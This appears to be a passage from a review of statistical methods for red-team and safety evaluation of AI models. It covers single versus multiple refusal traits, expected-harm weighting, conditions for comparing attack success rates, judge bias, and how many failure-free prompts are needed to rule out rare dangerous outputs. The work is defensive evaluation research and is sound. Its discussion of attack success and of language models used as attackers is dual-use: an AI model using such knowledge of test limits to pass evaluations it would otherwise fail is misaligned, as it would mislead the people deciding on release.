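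The audit also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated refusal ability. On a single scale, the two groups differed on 13 prompts by more than chance would explain, but with a separate scale for each prompt type, they differed on one. A single scale can therefore make developers look different on particular prompts because it mixes several behaviours. The researchers caution that separate scales could also hide real differences. They conclude that HarmBench's overall score does not isolate one refusal ability, but they do not determine how many traits are involved.

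*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found stronger evidence for a single trait. The study tested 61 configurations of AI models on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, and residuals within the same category of harm had an average correlation of only 0.027. On another benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, just above the study's cutoff of 3, which the paper calls borderline.

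Their simulation also shows that noise can hide a single trait. In artificial data with one trait, the main component explained 24% of the variation with one response per prompt, but 73% with ten. A low percentage therefore doesn't prove that there are several traits. Noise is less of a concern for the 47% in the eight-benchmark study, where each ability was estimated from hundreds of prompts.

The 61 configurations come from 16 base models run at different settings, so they are less varied than 61 separate models would be. Still, the three studies are compatible if refusing ordinary harmful requests is roughly one trait, while truthfulness and copying protected text are largely separate. In that case, a single θ is easier to defend for a narrow red-team exercise than for a broad audit.

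A model that is safer overall can still be worse on a particular measure. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared two families of locally run models, Borealis and Gemma 3, for possible use by Norwegian public agencies. In each of 36 scenarios, a language model played the user for five turns and also graded the conversation. The researchers ran each scenario ten times and reported an average safety score and a critical rate, the share of conversations with the worst grade.

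Across all scenarios, Borealis had a better average and a lower critical rate than Gemma at each of four matched sizes, though the smallest pair were too close to separate. In the language category, the average scores were similar, but Borealis had the higher critical rate at three sizes, by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points. An agency that cared most about severe failures in that category might prefer Gemma. The reversal is weak evidence, however, because 3.8 points is only three or four conversations per model if the four categories are about equal in size.

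### What θ leaves out

θ summarises how often reviewers rated the tested behaviour unsafe. The harm a variant does in use also depends on how often people make such requests and what happens when it complies:

expected harm = Σ (number of requests) × (chance of an unsafe response) × (harm per unsafe response), over all hazards

Imagine that out of every million requests, 1,000 ask for insults and one asks for help with a pathogen. Count the harm of an insult as 1 and that of a dangerous answer about pathogens as 100,000. Two variants might compare like this:

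| | Variant M | Variant N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe responses to insult requests | 10% | 2% |
| Unsafe responses to pathogen requests | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average over equal numbers of test prompts | 5.05% | 1.5% |
| Expected harm per million requests | 200 | 1,020 |

M fails the test more than three times as often as N, but N causes five times as much harm. A rubric with several levels captures some of the difference in severity, but its top level may cover both a vicious insult and instructions for making a weapon.

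Test prompts also differ from ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This does not show that the prompts differ from real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks was available. But estimating the rate in use from a rate measured on test prompts requires an assumption connecting the two.

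### When can attack success rates be compared?

Even as a measure of frequency, θ depends on how accurate the underlying verdicts are. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates, the share of harmful goals that attackers achieve.

The condition they call conceptual coherence requires attack success rates to estimate comparable quantities, using the same definition of success, range of harmful goals and counting rule. They criticise a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival, because it gave its own attack 392 attempts per goal and the rival only one.

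Measurement validity requires the prompts and judges to measure what they are supposed to. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another study's set of ten prompts about political activities and found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

Judges can also make equally safe systems look different. In one paper's example, two systems each give unsafe responses half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge catches 76% of system A's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones. For system B, the figures are 90% and 30%. The reported rates of unsafe responses are therefore 46% for A and 60% for B, a gap of 0.57 logits. A severity term can't remove this gap, because the judge is stricter with B than with A. The paper recommends reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system.

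In tests of their scoring tool, Gautam and colleagues found that the attacker (the language model playing the user) affected the scores about as much as the judge (the language model assigning them). The strongest attacker pushed even the safer models' scores so low that the differences between them nearly vanished. Strong attackers are useful for finding failures, but they may be poor for ranking models if every model fails.

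Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply these conditions to red-teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible. One confirmed failure is enough to show this, without any comparison.

### Can red-teaming rule out a rare catastrophe?

Kaur calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. Compare the hypothesis that a variant gives an unsafe response with probability p against the hypothesis that the true rate is half that. After n independent prompts with no failures, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by:

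[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and p = 1%, the odds fall by a factor of almost 14. With p = 0.1%, they are multiplied by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. The table shows how quickly the requirements grow:

| Unsafe rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no failure | Failure-free prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 4,602 |
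| 0.01% | 95% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks can support claims about common failures but are far too small for rare ones. The number of prompts required depends on the hypotheses. Comparing p with a rate much lower than p/2 would reduce it, but by about half at most. Writing prompts from shared templates increases the number required. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 of them provide only as much information as about 150 independent prompts.

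The required evidence also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe variant is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses are equally likely at first, the odds that the variant is unsafe must fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 failure-free prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur also argues that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, this is true when the rate in question is above about 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, even one failure is fewer than the riskier hypothesis predicts, so both results favour safety, the clean one more strongly. Below about 0.13%, a single failure is the stronger evidence. A reproducible failure also proves that the variant can produce the dangerous output, which no number of clean results can disprove.

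Skilled red-teamers may do better than a fixed list of prompts. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous variants and only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a variant is dangerous by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a rate of 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative, and measuring the 90% rate requires a variant already known to be dangerous. A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes hundreds of attempts, because each attempt builds on the last.

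When data are scarce, an analyst could use a latent-trait model to estimate θ from common failures and then predict the response to a much more dangerous request, but this works only if the same trait governs both. A one-trait model fitted to thousands of ratings on insults could produce a confident prediction about pathogens without any ratings on that subject.

### One scale or several?

A single scale suits decisions that need a ranking, such as which of five checkpoints to investigate first. It also gives more precise estimates when ratings are scarce. If 5% of a variant's 400 ratings are unsafe, its risk estimate has a standard error of about 0.23 logits. Splitting those ratings equally among seven hazards raises the standard error for each to about 0.61, and getting each back to 0.23 would take 2,800 ratings in total.

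The HarmBench audit accepts that a composite score can rank overall safety even if it measures several behaviours. But every variant must then be rated on the same mix of hazards, or the analyst must weight the results to a common mix. Connecting all the variants through shared reviewers does not ensure that the mix is the same.

Separate scales suit decisions about particular dangers, such as whether a variant is safe enough to answer questions about biology. A low average risk can hide a serious weakness in one area, and a separate scale shows the developer what to fix. Each scale needs its own connected design, because a reviewer's severity can differ between hazards. It also needs enough ratings of every variant to support the decision. For a rare hazard, that may be more ratings than anyone can collect.

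A statistical model with correlated traits is a compromise between one overall risk score and a separate, unrelated score for each hazard. If biological and cybercrime risk usually go together, ratings on one improve the estimate of the other. But with only 20 variants, the correlation is uncertain, and an unusual variant may not follow it. If nobody has tested a variant on a hazard, the estimate is only a prediction from its other results.

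A decision-maker who needs one ranking from several scales should first check whether one variant is safer on every hazard. If so, that variant will rank as safer under any positive weights. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much each hazard matters. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* recommends that evaluators justify the weights in any combined score, because the weights express a judgement about which outcomes matter.

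The analyst can also calculate which weights would reverse the ranking. In the example of M and N, N does less harm only if one dangerous answer about pathogens is less harmful than about 8,900 insults. People can debate that comparison directly, whereas with a single θ the number of prompts of each kind would have determined the relative weights.
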